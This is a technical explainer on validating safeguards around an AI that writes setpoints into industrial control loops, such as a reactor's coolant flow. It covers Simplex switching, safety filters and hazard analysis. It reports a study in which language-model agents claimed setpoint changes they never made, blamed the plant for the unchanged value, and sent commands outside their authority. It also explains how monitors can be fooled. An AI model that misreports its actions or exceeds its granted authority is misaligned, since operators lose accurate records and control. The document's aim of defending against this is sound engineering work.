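# Validating the containment layer before an autonomous AI is connected to live control loops

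## What is a containment layer around an AI in a control loop?

A containment layer is everything outside an AI that limits the damage a harmful command from it can do: restricted interfaces, checks on commands, monitors, a fallback controller and a means of disconnecting the AI. Some operators of industrial plants now let an AI adjust running equipment. They can rarely prove that it will never send a harmful command, so the case for safety has to rest on the containment layer. Validating the layer means gathering evidence, before the AI gets live control, that these safeguards work on the plant in question. Engineers have long experience of validating protective equipment but much less of doing so around an AI, and no single established procedure covers the whole job.

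### The plant and its controls

In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, coolant runs through a jacket around the vessel to carry the heat away. A meter measures the coolant flow, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a valve until they match. This cycle is a control loop. The target is its setpoint, and the valve is its actuator, the part that acts on the process. Engineers also stack loops, so that a slower one measures the temperature inside the reactor and calculates the coolant setpoint for the faster one to hold. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Operational technology means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

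The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. Engineers write the program on a separate workstation and load it into the PLC. A supervisory system above the PLCs sends them setpoints, collects their readings and shows operators the state of the plant. Within one site, this is usually a distributed control system. For equipment spread over long distances, such as a pipeline or power grid, it is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system.

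The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. In the reactor, it would shut off the reactant feed and open an emergency cooling valve. NIST describes the SIS as "often" independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in the control system does not disable it. An operator who relies on that independence should check it on the actual plant.

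Now put an AI in charge of the slower loop. The numbers here are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic. Every minute the AI reads the plant's measurements and writes a new coolant setpoint. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C. Above 110 °C the reaction produces heat faster than any cooling can remove it, and nobody can stop the runaway. The worst command available to the AI raises the temperature by 2 °C a minute, and the SIS trips at 105 °C. If the worst command stands, the reactor reaches the trip point after 12.5 minutes and the point of no return after 15, so the SIS has two and a half minutes in which to work. (A real reactor of this kind would heat faster as it got hotter. The example holds the rate constant.)

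### Four grants of authority

How much the layer has to do depends first on what the operator lets the AI touch.

The AI may only advise, for example by recommending a coolant setpoint that a person decides whether to enter. That person is then the check on the AI. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) gives some idea of how good that check needs to be. It tested four language models on interpreting readings and diagnosing incidents, using records from a real air-handling system of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. The models avoided the most tempting misjudgment in 60.5% of trials when given only the names, units and quality flags of the measured points, and in 80.2% when given a detailed written description of the system. The tasks were deliberately tricky, but an operator who followed even the better-informed models without question would have gone wrong about one time in five.

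The AI in the reactor example has more authority than this, because it writes the coolant setpoint into the control system with no person in between. The PLC still runs the fast loop and enforces any limits engineers have programmed into it.

An AI that drives actuators positions the valve itself, with no conventional controller in between. Public accounts do not always make clear which of these two arrangements a plant has. Yokogawa (2025), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that several of its AI agents "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company reports early savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam. The announcement does not specify whether the agents move valves or send setpoints to existing loops, which someone validating the containment layer would need to know.

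Finally, the AI may rewrite the control logic, which is the program inside the controller. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write a program for a sorting line, deploy it and then modify it for a harder version of the task, with no manual intervention after each prompt. The sorting line was only three coloured LEDs and a camera wired to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, so the result is weak evidence about industrial plants. The researchers consider direct real-time control by an AI very risky and prefer to have the AI write deterministic code that drives the actuators.

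That argument is only partly convincing, because deterministic code can do the same wrong thing every time. An AI that can load a new program into a PLC can also delete the limits in the old one. Any check in that PLC is therefore no longer outside the AI, which makes the fourth grant the widest for containment purposes. NIST recommends leaving the key switch on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. On equipment where the switch physically blocks program changes, this withholds the grant altogether. For operators who want AI-written logic, *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a compromise in which coding agents draft and repair PLC programs, while software outside the agent runs the checks and controls whether the programs are accepted. Any edit made after validation triggers the checks again.

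### What different kinds of AI can send

A trained optimiser combines a model fitted to plant data with a search routine. The model predicts the result of each candidate setpoint, such as the energy use, and the routine picks the best candidate. The optimiser then outputs a number for each variable on a fixed list. A reinforcement-learning controller has learned by trial and error, usually on a simulator, which action earns the most reward in each situation. Yokogawa's agents learned on a simulator before the company connected them to the plant's control system. This kind of controller also normally outputs numbers in a fixed format. Both systems can choose a terrible number, particularly in conditions unlike those of their training, but they can only send commands to equipment that someone has connected to their outputs.

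A language-model agent produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into calls to tools. The agent can name any equipment it has read about and attempt anything its tools and passwords allow, so its interface is narrow only if someone has restricted it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that a script supplied to an agent that runs laboratory instruments might open its own connection to the control system and bypass the controlled tool. It therefore recommends routing such scripts through the same access-controlled interface as everything else.

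Joo and Kim also let language-model agents change setpoints on the live air-handling plant. Every command went through one write path and a fixed sequence of checks. These checked whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had written to the plant recently, and whether the change respected limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time between changes. In 14 runs, the agents brought the temperature or dew point into its target band 12 times. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached the checks. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step.

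The refusal rate overstates how reckless the agents were, because the experimenters had not told them which setpoint they could change and left them to find out from the refusals. The most common violation was trying to change the chilled-water setpoint, which happened eleven times. This was reasonable engineering, since the plant's own knowledge base advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint, but it was still outside the agents' authority. A containment layer therefore has to block unauthorized commands even when they are well informed.

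### The parts of the layer and their established names

In the reactor, the layer might consist of the following.

| Part | In the reactor | Nearest established term |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | The AI's account can write the coolant setpoint and nothing else | Least privilege |
| Command check | Software rejects a setpoint that is out of range or changes too fast | Safety filter |
| Monitor | A separate program watches the reactor temperature through its own sensor | Safety monitor |
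| Fallback controller | The conventional temperature loop takes back the coolant setpoint | Recovery function |
| Means of disconnection | A switch, automatic or manual, cuts off the AI's commands | Run-time assurance switch |

It is better to treat the SIS as separate from the containment layer, even though a trip limits what the AI's commands can do and so fits the layer's literal definition. The SIS responds to overheating from any cause, including a burst coolant pipe, and the plant would have it even without an AI. An operator who counts the SIS both as part of the layer and as the backstop behind it counts the same protection twice.

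"Containment layer" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. The standard closest to the subject, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), does not define it. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued voluntary guidance with partner agencies on AI in operational technology, and its terminology appendix does not include the phrase either. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) uses "containment" more narrowly, to mean a limit on which software tools an agent can call.

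ASTM's term is run-time assurance, a method that keeps a system in a safe state while it operates, even though one component is "unassured", meaning that nobody has sufficient evidence of the rigour behind it. A safety monitor watches the unassured component, the behaviour of the whole system, or both. When a value passes a trigger threshold, the monitor commands a switch to hand control to a recovery function. An input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use it. ASTM presents this as an alternative to design-time assurance, the traditional approach of showing in advance that each component is sound. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism as a filter between the main controller and the plant that switches to a backup or modifies the command. The idea has since spread to telecoms, where *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026)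 proposes a dedicated assurance layer for AI that manages networks.

These terms fit the reactor well, but ASTM wrote its practice for unmanned aircraft and mentions crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems as possible extensions. Applying it to a chemical plant is an inference from aviation practice. Process engineers call an independent barrier against a hazardous event a "protection layer"; the SIS and a pressure relief valve are examples. A containment layer qualifies as one only if it is actually independent of the other barriers and of the AI.

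### Keeping the layer independent of the AI

An AI's training and written instructions can make harmful commands rarer, which reduces the number of demands on the containment layer (occasions when it must act to prevent harm). But the layer must still work when the training and instructions fail, so no part of it can rely on them. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends treating the agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" and enforcing the limits in firmware or the control system wherever possible.

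The AI's reports of its own actions deserve no more trust. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses described five changes, four of them with read-back values. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. A monitor that took its data from that agent would have received false data. ASTM's general rule is that run-time assurance components may not directly use and trust anything unassured. For the reactor, this means that the monitor needs its own temperature reading, the AI's user account must have no write access to the fallback controller, and the layer's log is the official record of commands.

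Independence also helps commercially, because operators will want to replace the AI with newer versions. ASTM lists easier upgrades of the unassured component among the benefits of its architecture. If the layer's safety argument depended on how one particular model behaves, every new version would undermine it.

### Verification, validation, assessment and certification

Verification checks that the layer meets its specification. Suppose the specification limits each change in the reactor's coolant setpoint to a small step. If a tester sends larger steps and the layer rejects them all, it passes.

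Validation checks whether the installed layer achieves the intended safety in real use, and the same layer could fail this check. The AI might reduce cooling by a small, permitted step every minute until the reactor overheats. The software would have met its specification, but the specification would have been wrong. Results from the air-handling plant suggest that this risk is not only theoretical, since the limit on cumulative change stopped nine commands there and the limit on step size stopped only one. Those runs did not validate the layer, however, because Joo and Kim were studying what the agents knew and did, not trying to make the layer fail.

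Assessment is a judgment, preferably by someone independent of the design team, of whether the evidence from verification and validation supports the safety claim. Certification is a narrower and more formal statement by a certification body that a product, process or person conforms to a named standard. A certified PLC is a good component for a containment layer, but its certificate cannot show that the engineers chose the right temperature limit for a particular reactor.

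The work follows roughly this order, though no single standard sets out the whole sequence. The operator identifies the hazards and sets a reliability target for the layer. Engineers design the layer to meet the target, verify it against its specification, and agree on the pass criteria before the main tests begin. They test first in simulation, then with real controllers connected to a simulated plant, then on the live plant with the AI's commands recorded but not carried out. At each stage they also search for failures that ordinary test cases would miss. The AI gets live control only after an independent assessor has reviewed the evidence and whoever has the authority has then approved a stated use.

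## How does the layer keep the AI's commands within safe limits?

Suppose the reactor is running steadily at 80 °C with a coolant flow of 80 litres a minute, and the AI sends a new flow setpoint of 76 litres a minute to save pumping energy. (The temperature and flow figures are illustrative.) Several things have to happen before the valve moves.

### From the AI's request to the valve

The request first reaches the restricted interface, which blocks requests for anything other than the coolant setpoint. The interface also authenticates the message by checking that the AI's account sent it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a replay of an old message. Authentication does not test whether the command is sensible.

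The layer then checks each setpoint against numerical limits, such as a flow of 40 to 120 litres a minute, a change of up to 5 in one step, and a total change of up to 15 in an hour. If the current setpoint is 80, a new setpoint of 76 passes all of these checks, but 60 fails the step limit. The engineers have to decide in advance whether the layer refuses such a command or trims it to 75. Trimming keeps the output in range whatever the AI sends, but the layer should at least report the value it used. Otherwise, the AI goes on planning for a flow that the plant does not have.

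Some checks depend on the state of the plant. A small cut in cooling that is harmless at a steady 80 °C is dangerous at 92 °C and rising. The layer might refuse any reduction in cooling when the temperature is above 88 °C, a coolant pump is out of service, or an operator has the loop in manual. In *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer*, Siemens advertises its own gateway for this kind of checking, which compares each AI suggestion with machine state, interlocks, permissions and plant rules before anything reaches a PLC, but it provides no test results.

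If a check exists only in the gateway, anyone who reaches the PLC by another route bypasses it. The Top 20 secure PLC coding practices, described in Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'*, include validating operator-screen inputs in the PLC as well as at the screen. PERA's *Secure PLC programming* explains another of the practices, assigning separate blocks of the controller's memory to reading, writing and validation, which can prevent unauthorized writes. In the reactor, the AI's request would be written to one block, and the PLC's own code would copy it to the working setpoint only after the checks. The list covers PLC programming in general, so applying it to AI commands is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

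Google's data centres offer an early industrial example of checking an AI's commands twice. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI in the cloud that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose cooling actions. The AI system checked these actions against a list of constraints written by the operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own constraints before acting. The AI also discarded actions in which it had low confidence. This is useful but cannot count towards containment, because the AI itself produces the confidence figure.

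Once the PLC accepts 76, it adjusts the valve. Reading the setpoint back confirms only that the PLC stored the number, and the valve may have stuck. A flow meter that the AI cannot write to gives better evidence, and the PLC can raise an alarm if the flow has not come close to 76 within, say, 30 seconds. PERA recommends such timers for physical actions, along with cross-checks between different measurements. The simplest cross-check compares paired signals. Dale Peterson's *It's Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) points out that a valve cannot be open and closed at the same time, so if the PLC receives both signals, something is wrong.

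### Heartbeats, fallback and a smooth hand-over

Checking commands doesn't help if the AI stops sending them. If the AI's computer freezes just after setting a low flow, the PLC keeps applying that setting. Engineers therefore add a heartbeat, a counter that the AI's software increases on every cycle. The PLC restarts a timer whenever the counter changes and switches to the fallback controller if the timer runs out. For an AI that acts every minute, the timer might be set to 90 seconds.

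The loop that calculates the commands must also produce the heartbeat counter. If a background process produces it, the heartbeat continues even when that loop has hung. Even then, a heartbeat from the right loop proves little more than that a program is running. In Joo and Kim's trial, an agent reported changes for over three hours without making any, and it would probably have kept a heartbeat going throughout.

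The monitor needs a heartbeat too, so that the layer switches to fallback if the monitor stops working. Fallback can itself be unsafe, however, if it relies on the part that failed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes control to prevent a crash into the ground. Its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, because with a faulty navigation system the aircraft could roll inverted and pull down into the terrain. The reactor has a milder version of this problem. If the monitor and the fallback loop share a thermometer and it fails, the layer will hand control to a loop using the same wrong temperature. The fallback needs its own measurement or a fixed action that requires none, such as full cooling.

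SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance emphasizes failsafe mechanisms. How a failsafe takes over matters as much as having one. At Google, operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control would pass "seamlessly" to the conventional on-site rules, but Gasparik and colleagues do not explain how the handover works.

A conventional temperature controller adds up its past errors and uses the sum to set its output. While the AI is in control, the idle controller may still measure a small error and keep adding until its output reaches 110 litres a minute. If the PLC switched over at that moment, the flow would jump from 76 to 110. Process engineers usually prevent this with a method called bumpless transfer, in which the idle controller tracks the setpoint in force and resets its sum on every cycle so that its output also reads 76.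 When it takes over, it starts from 76 and moves gradually.

A smooth transfer to the conventional loop is suitable when an operator wants to take back control or when the heartbeat is lost at 80 °C. If the reactor is overheating, the layer should go to full cooling at once and bring in the conventional loop later, because a smooth transfer would start from the flow that caused the overheating.

### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

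The Simplex architecture is a form of run-time assurance in which a verified decision module monitors the plant. The module switches control from the unverified AI to a verified baseline controller while that controller can still recover the plant.

The decision module has to check more than whether the next state is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that physical systems have inertia, so by the time that check fails, it may be too late to act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is still within its limits because it has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A controller can use the system's real actuators to keep it within its limits indefinitely only from a smaller set of states inside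 those limits. Simplex has to switch before the plant leaves that set.

For the reactor, the calculation works backwards from the SIS trip at 105 °C. The layer should recover before the temperature reaches that point, because otherwise its own interventions would place demands on the SIS.

| Allowance | Subtract | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| SIS trip | – | 105 °C |
| The SIS sensor may read high and trip early | 1 °C | 104 °C |
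| The reactor keeps heating after full cooling starts | 6 °C | 98 °C |
| One minute to detect and switch, at 2 °C a minute | 2 °C | 96 °C |
| The monitor's sensor may read low | 1 °C | 95 °C |

Running the sequence forwards shows that a limit of 95 °C leaves no margin. The monitor reads 95 °C when the true temperature is 96 °C. A minute later the reactor is at 98 °C and full cooling starts. The temperature peaks at 104 °C, which an SIS sensor reading one degree high shows as 105 °C, and the SIS trips. Adding one degree of margin lowers the limit to 94 °C. Starting from 80 °C, the worst command takes seven minutes to reach that limit.

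The longer the delay, the lower the limit must be. Before any margin, the limit is 97 − 2d °C, where d is the delay in minutes. That gives 95 °C for one minute, 91 °C for three and 87 °C for five. At eight and a half minutes the limit equals the normal operating temperature, so the AI could never run. The delay lasts from when the reactor crosses the limit until full cooling starts. It includes the sensor's response, the interval between readings, the network, the monitor's decision and the travel of the valve. Averaging the temperature over several minutes gives a steadier reading, but it adds to the delay and so lowers the limit.

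The least certain entry is the 6 °C of continued heating. It depends on the heat stored in the vessel, the coolant temperature and the condition of the jacket, and it assumes that full cooling starts immediately. On a real reactor, engineers would also have to replace the constant 2 °C a minute with the higher heating rate found near 100 °C. The calculation errs toward caution in ignoring the limit on step size, which would slow the AI's worst approach.

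*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) builds Simplex into a research agenda for systems that use large general-purpose models, including language models. In its design, these models help with perception, planning and specifications, but they do not control the physical system directly, even when a safe controller is in reserve. An operator who lets a language-model agent write setpoints has gone further than this design allows.

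Simplex also depends on a verified baseline controller. For a linear plant with linear limits, engineers can compute both the controller and the switching rule. Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for nonlinear plants, and a runaway reaction is strongly nonlinear.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the command before it runs

Mehmood and colleagues get around this by moving the proof from the design office to the running system. In their Black-Box Simplex architecture, neither the AI nor the baseline controller needs prior verification. Each control cycle goes like this:

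1. The AI proposes one command, for example a coolant flow of 70.
2. The baseline controller adds a recovery plan to it, for example full cooling followed by an orderly shutdown.
3. The decision module predicts the result of the whole sequence with a model of the plant. It accepts the sequence only if the plant stays within limits throughout, and would stay there forever if the last command were repeated.
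4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and sends its first command to the plant. If the sequence fails, or the prediction takes too long, the module discards it and sends the next command from the last sequence that passed.

In classic Simplex, the decision module determines when to switch to a controller that engineers trust. Here neither controller is trusted, and the module passes a command only if a checked recovery sequence follows it. The first theorem shows that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided that the plant starts with one safe stored sequence and the module makes no mistakes. This holds because the module only ever replaces one safe sequence with another. A useless module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem states when the AI keeps full control: its commands must always leave a way to recover, the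 baseline controller must find that way, and the module must recognize it.

All the demonstrations were simulations. In one, three F-16s flew towards the same point using collision-avoidance neural networks designed for two aircraft. With the networks alone, two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin is enough only if the prediction is almost exact, and the paper describes a single flight model, which apparently was used both to simulate the aircraft and to run the checks. A real plant would not match its model so closely. In a separate study with simulated robots, the researchers did allow for sensor error and disturbances by predicting a range of possible states, and each check took about 2 milliseconds.

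Speed should be less of a problem for a reactor whose AI acts once a minute. The harder parts are the reactor model and the requirement that the reactor can stay in a safe state indefinitely. A car can pull over and stop, but a reactor is not always safe under full cooling. If the feed continues, unreacted material can build up in the cold vessel and react all at once later, so the recovery plan has to end with the feed off.

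### Safety filters: changing the command as little as possible

Both forms of Simplex choose between whole commands, whereas a safety filter adjusts the AI's command only as much as safety requires. Safety filters usually use control barrier functions, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues survey in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019).

Let x be the state of the plant, meaning the temperatures, flows and other quantities that determine what it does next. Let h(x) be a number that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside, so the safe set is every state where h(x) ≥ 0. Let u be the command that goes to the plant and u_AI the one the AI requested. The filter picks the u closest to u_AI that satisfies

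dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. (In the general theory, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does.) With a large margin, the right-hand side is well below zero and the margin may shrink quickly. As the margin gets smaller, so does the permitted rate. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, and the margin may not shrink at all.

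In a simplified reactor where cooling acts instantly, the temperature T changes by 4 − 0.05u °C a minute, where u is the coolant flow in litres a minute. The temperature is steady at a flow of 80 and rises by 2 °C a minute at the minimum flow of 40, which the AI requests throughout. The margin is h = 94 − T, and the filter limits the temperature rise to αh °C a minute, with α = 0.2 per minute. At 84 °C, the margin is 10 and the permitted rise is 2 °C a minute, so the request passes unchanged. At 89 °C, the permitted rise is 1 °C a minute, so the filter raises the flow to 60. At 94 °C, no rise is permitted, so it holds the flow at 80. If α were 1, the filter would let the request through until 92 °C and then have to raise the flow much more sharply.

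Three kinds of error can undo this.

*The plant model can be wrong.* The filter uses the model to predict dh/dt. Suppose deposits in the jacket reduce the cooling effect of each litre from 0.05 to 0.04. At 94 °C the filter sends 80 litres and predicts a steady temperature, but the reactor warms by 0.8 °C a minute. Ames and colleagues point out that the inequality also pulls the plant back after it leaves the safe set. Here the filter does keep adding coolant as the temperature climbs, but if the AI keeps requesting less cooling, the temperature settles at 99 °C, five degrees outside the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems that deviate from their models. Filters with such guarantees typically assume a bound on the disturbance, and someone still has to show that the real plant stays within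 it.

The filter can fail if its state estimate is wrong. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the filter calculates 3 °C more margin than there is, and it holds the reactor at an actual 97 °C while every number in the software looks correct.

*The actuator limits are wrong.* At 94 °C the filter needs at least 80 litres a minute. If a worn pump delivers no more than 70, no available command satisfies the inequality. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute a region in which a permissible command exists. The engineers must decide in advance what the layer does outside such a region if the calculation has no answer. For the reactor, it should send maximum cooling and call for a shutdown.

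Using h = 94 − T on the real reactor would be an easy mistake. Unlike the simplified reactor, the real one keeps heating for another 6 °C after full cooling starts, so the filter could act too late even with a perfect model. Ames and colleagues avoid this by defining h as the smallest margin the plant would reach if a chosen recovery action began now. For the reactor, h becomes the gap between 104 °C and the predicted peak under full cooling. At the worst heating rate, this is 98 − T. The same 98 °C appears in the switching calculation before the allowances for delay and the monitor's sensor.

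Writing down a barrier function does not prove that it works. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that an earlier method used predefined barrier functions that nobody had formally verified, so the method had no guarantee of correctness. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues designed a filter for industrial systems with one parameter that sets how aggressively it intervenes. They also offer a faster, learned approximation for when computing time is short, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version. Anyone validating such a filter needs to know which version is running on the plant.

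### What happened when a robot tested the switching rule

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests a Simplex design in simulation and then on a real wheeled robot meant for delivering parcels on pavements. The safety requirement was to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The design had two fallback controllers instead of one. Both used the same path-following method, one at 1.0 metre a second and the other at 1.5. The slower one could recover from more situations.

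Before the runs, the researchers computed the starting states from which each fallback would bring the robot back to the path without breaking the 1-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes of computing for each candidate. During a run, the decision module predicted where the unverified controller's command would take the robot. The command went through if either fallback could recover from there. Otherwise, the most recently approved fallback took over, and it could later pass control to the faster one.

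The first tests used the same simplified equations as the safety calculation. In 4,000 runs across four set-ups, the researchers made the unverified controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. Looking ahead one 0.05-second control step was enough to keep the robot within safe limits, and the largest deviation was 0.982 metres. With two fallbacks, the unverified controller could take the robot slightly further off the path before the module took over, an average of 0.439 metres compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres for the single fallbacks.

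In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, looking ahead one, two or five steps was no longer enough to stay within the limit, but ten steps was. The researchers then tested the real robot on circular tracks of three curvatures, again with deliberate steering faults. These totals combine the three curvatures and the three fallback set-ups (slower, faster, and both together).

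| Look-ahead | Fallback takeovers | Limit violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A rule that had worked in every run under its own equations failed in more than half of the takeovers on the physical robot. Ten steps, which results from the realistic simulator had supported, also failed three times. All three failures occurred in the set-up with both fallbacks, where the extra switching had looked like an improvement in simulation. The researchers attribute them to switching directly to the faster fallback in the middle of a recovery. Each fallback on its own stayed within the limit at ten steps.

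Finally, the researchers let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. In three runs, the largest deviation was 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over about once per run, for about a second at most. The decision module took an average of 0.028 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond cycle. Its slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average, and the researchers want a formal timing analysis to find out why.

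The warning about simplified models also applies to a reactor. The robot's look-ahead plays the same part as the reactor's allowances for delay and continued heating. Simplified equations made the look-ahead too short, and a reactor model that left out the lag in the cooling jacket would similarly make the switching limit too high. The numbers do not carry over, because two quantities described the robot's position relative to its path, whereas a chemical plant may have dozens of interacting variables, some of them unmeasured. A delivery robot can also usually stop, but a hot reactor cannot stop making heat on command. The researchers leave other kinds of system and larger numbers of variables to future work. The faults on the circular tracks were of one kind, and 70 takeovers without a violation are far too few to support a claim about rare failures.

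### How cautious should the limit be?

A longer look-ahead made the robot safer by taking control away earlier. The reactor's engineers could make the same tradeoff by setting the limit at 88 °C instead of 94 °C, which would gain three minutes at the worst heating rate. The lower limit would sacrifice almost nothing if the AI does its useful work between 78 and 84 °C, but it would remove most of the reason for having the AI if the best yield is at 90 °C.

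Google's experience suggests that an AI can still be useful within narrow limits. Gasparik and colleagues restricted the AI to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. By the company's own figures, the improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12% to around 30% within nine months. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which seems the right order.

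Excessive caution can also make a plant less safe, because people switch off equipment that interrupts them for no reason. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out what counted as interference, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The developers used the results to decide that a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. A reactor has no exact equivalent, but operators could similarly be asked at what temperature they would take over themselves.

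The layer can also switch control back and forth repeatedly. Suppose it returns control of the coolant to the AI as soon as the reactor falls below 94 °C. If the AI's command is still the worst one, the temperature can return to the limit within seconds of the heating resuming. Each cycle wears the valve and gives the hand-over another chance to go wrong. Filters can also switch rapidly, though the literature is divided on how serious the problem is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes filters as having smooth output that avoids this chatter, while Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory still receives noisy measurements. A filter can also stop the AI from doing harm without letting it do anything useful. *Control Barrier Function-Based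 Safety Filters* (2025) studies cases in which a filtered system settles at an unwanted point or falls into an endless cycle.

The standard way to stop control from switching back and forth between the AI and the fallback is to make the return to the AI harder than the takeover. Designers can set the return threshold well below the takeover threshold (hysteresis), or they can latch the switch so that the fallback stays in charge until a separate release condition is met. Jäger and colleagues varied their return threshold and found no systematic effect, but they attributed this to the shape of the robot's safe region, so their result is no reason to leave hysteresis out elsewhere. For the reactor, a reasonable release condition would be ten minutes below 85 °C and an operator's agreement. The operator matters because the AI may still be faulty after the reactor cools, and an automatic return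 would put it back in charge.

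## What must the layer prevent, and how reliable must it be?

The 94 °C limit protects the reactor from one hazard, a coolant setpoint that stays too low. A layer that misses every other hazard would still pass tests built around that one, so the team first needs a list of what the AI's commands could do to the plant. Process engineers usually make this list with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a useful addition when the equipment makes decisions.

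### Listing the hazards

In a HAZOP, engineers and operators take the plant one section at a time and combine each physical quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late". For a deviation such as "less coolant flow", the team writes down its causes (a worn pump, a stuck valve, a setpoint of 40 from the AI), its consequence (a runaway reaction) and the existing safeguards. The method covers pipes and pumps thoroughly, but the AI appears as just one more cause of low flow, and the team can easily move on without asking when the AI would send such a setpoint.

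STPA focuses on commands instead. As Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the team first names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who commands what and which measurements come back. The team uses this to identify unsafe commands and work out what could cause each one. In *STPA to Subsea*, Kim writes that the method covers more than older ones, including unsafe decisions and poor coordination, though only "theoretically". Using STPA early saves redesign, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that it also helps with systems already in operation. This partly applies to an operator adding an AI to an old plant.

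A command can be unsafe in four ways, a set the handbook describes as provably complete. This is how they apply to the reactor's coolant setpoint.

| Type | Example in the reactor | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI leaves the flow at 76 after an operator raises the feed rate | The temperature monitor, since there is no command to check |
| Wrong | The AI cuts the flow while the reactor is at 92 °C and rising | The check on plant state |
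| Too early or too late | The AI cuts the flow for a planned feed reduction before the feed has fallen | The check on plant state, if it includes the feed rate |
| Held too long | The AI keeps the flow at 95 while the reactor cools and the feed continues | Nothing so far |

The last row shows a gap in the limits. The AI can raise the cooling flow from 80 to 95 litres a minute in three steps of 5 without breaking the range, step or hourly limit. In the simplified reactor, the temperature then falls by 0.75 °C a minute and reaches 35 °C after an hour, causing the same build-up of unreacted material as prolonged full cooling. The high-temperature limit does not prevent this, so the layer also needs a low-temperature limit at which it cuts off the feed.

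The handbook requires each entry to name the controller, the type of error, the command, the conditions that make it unsafe and the hazard it leads to. The conditions must describe the actual state of the plant. For example, "The AI cuts the flow while the reactor is at 92 °C" is correct, but "The AI cuts the flow because it believes the reactor is at 82 °C" includes a cause, which belongs to the next step. The team also lists an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists for it, because the safeguard may fail.

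### Stale data, a lost AI and a confused operator

The search for causes covers the whole control loop. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists delayed or missing feedback, a wrong model of the process, conflicting commands and missing communication with another controller among the possible causes.

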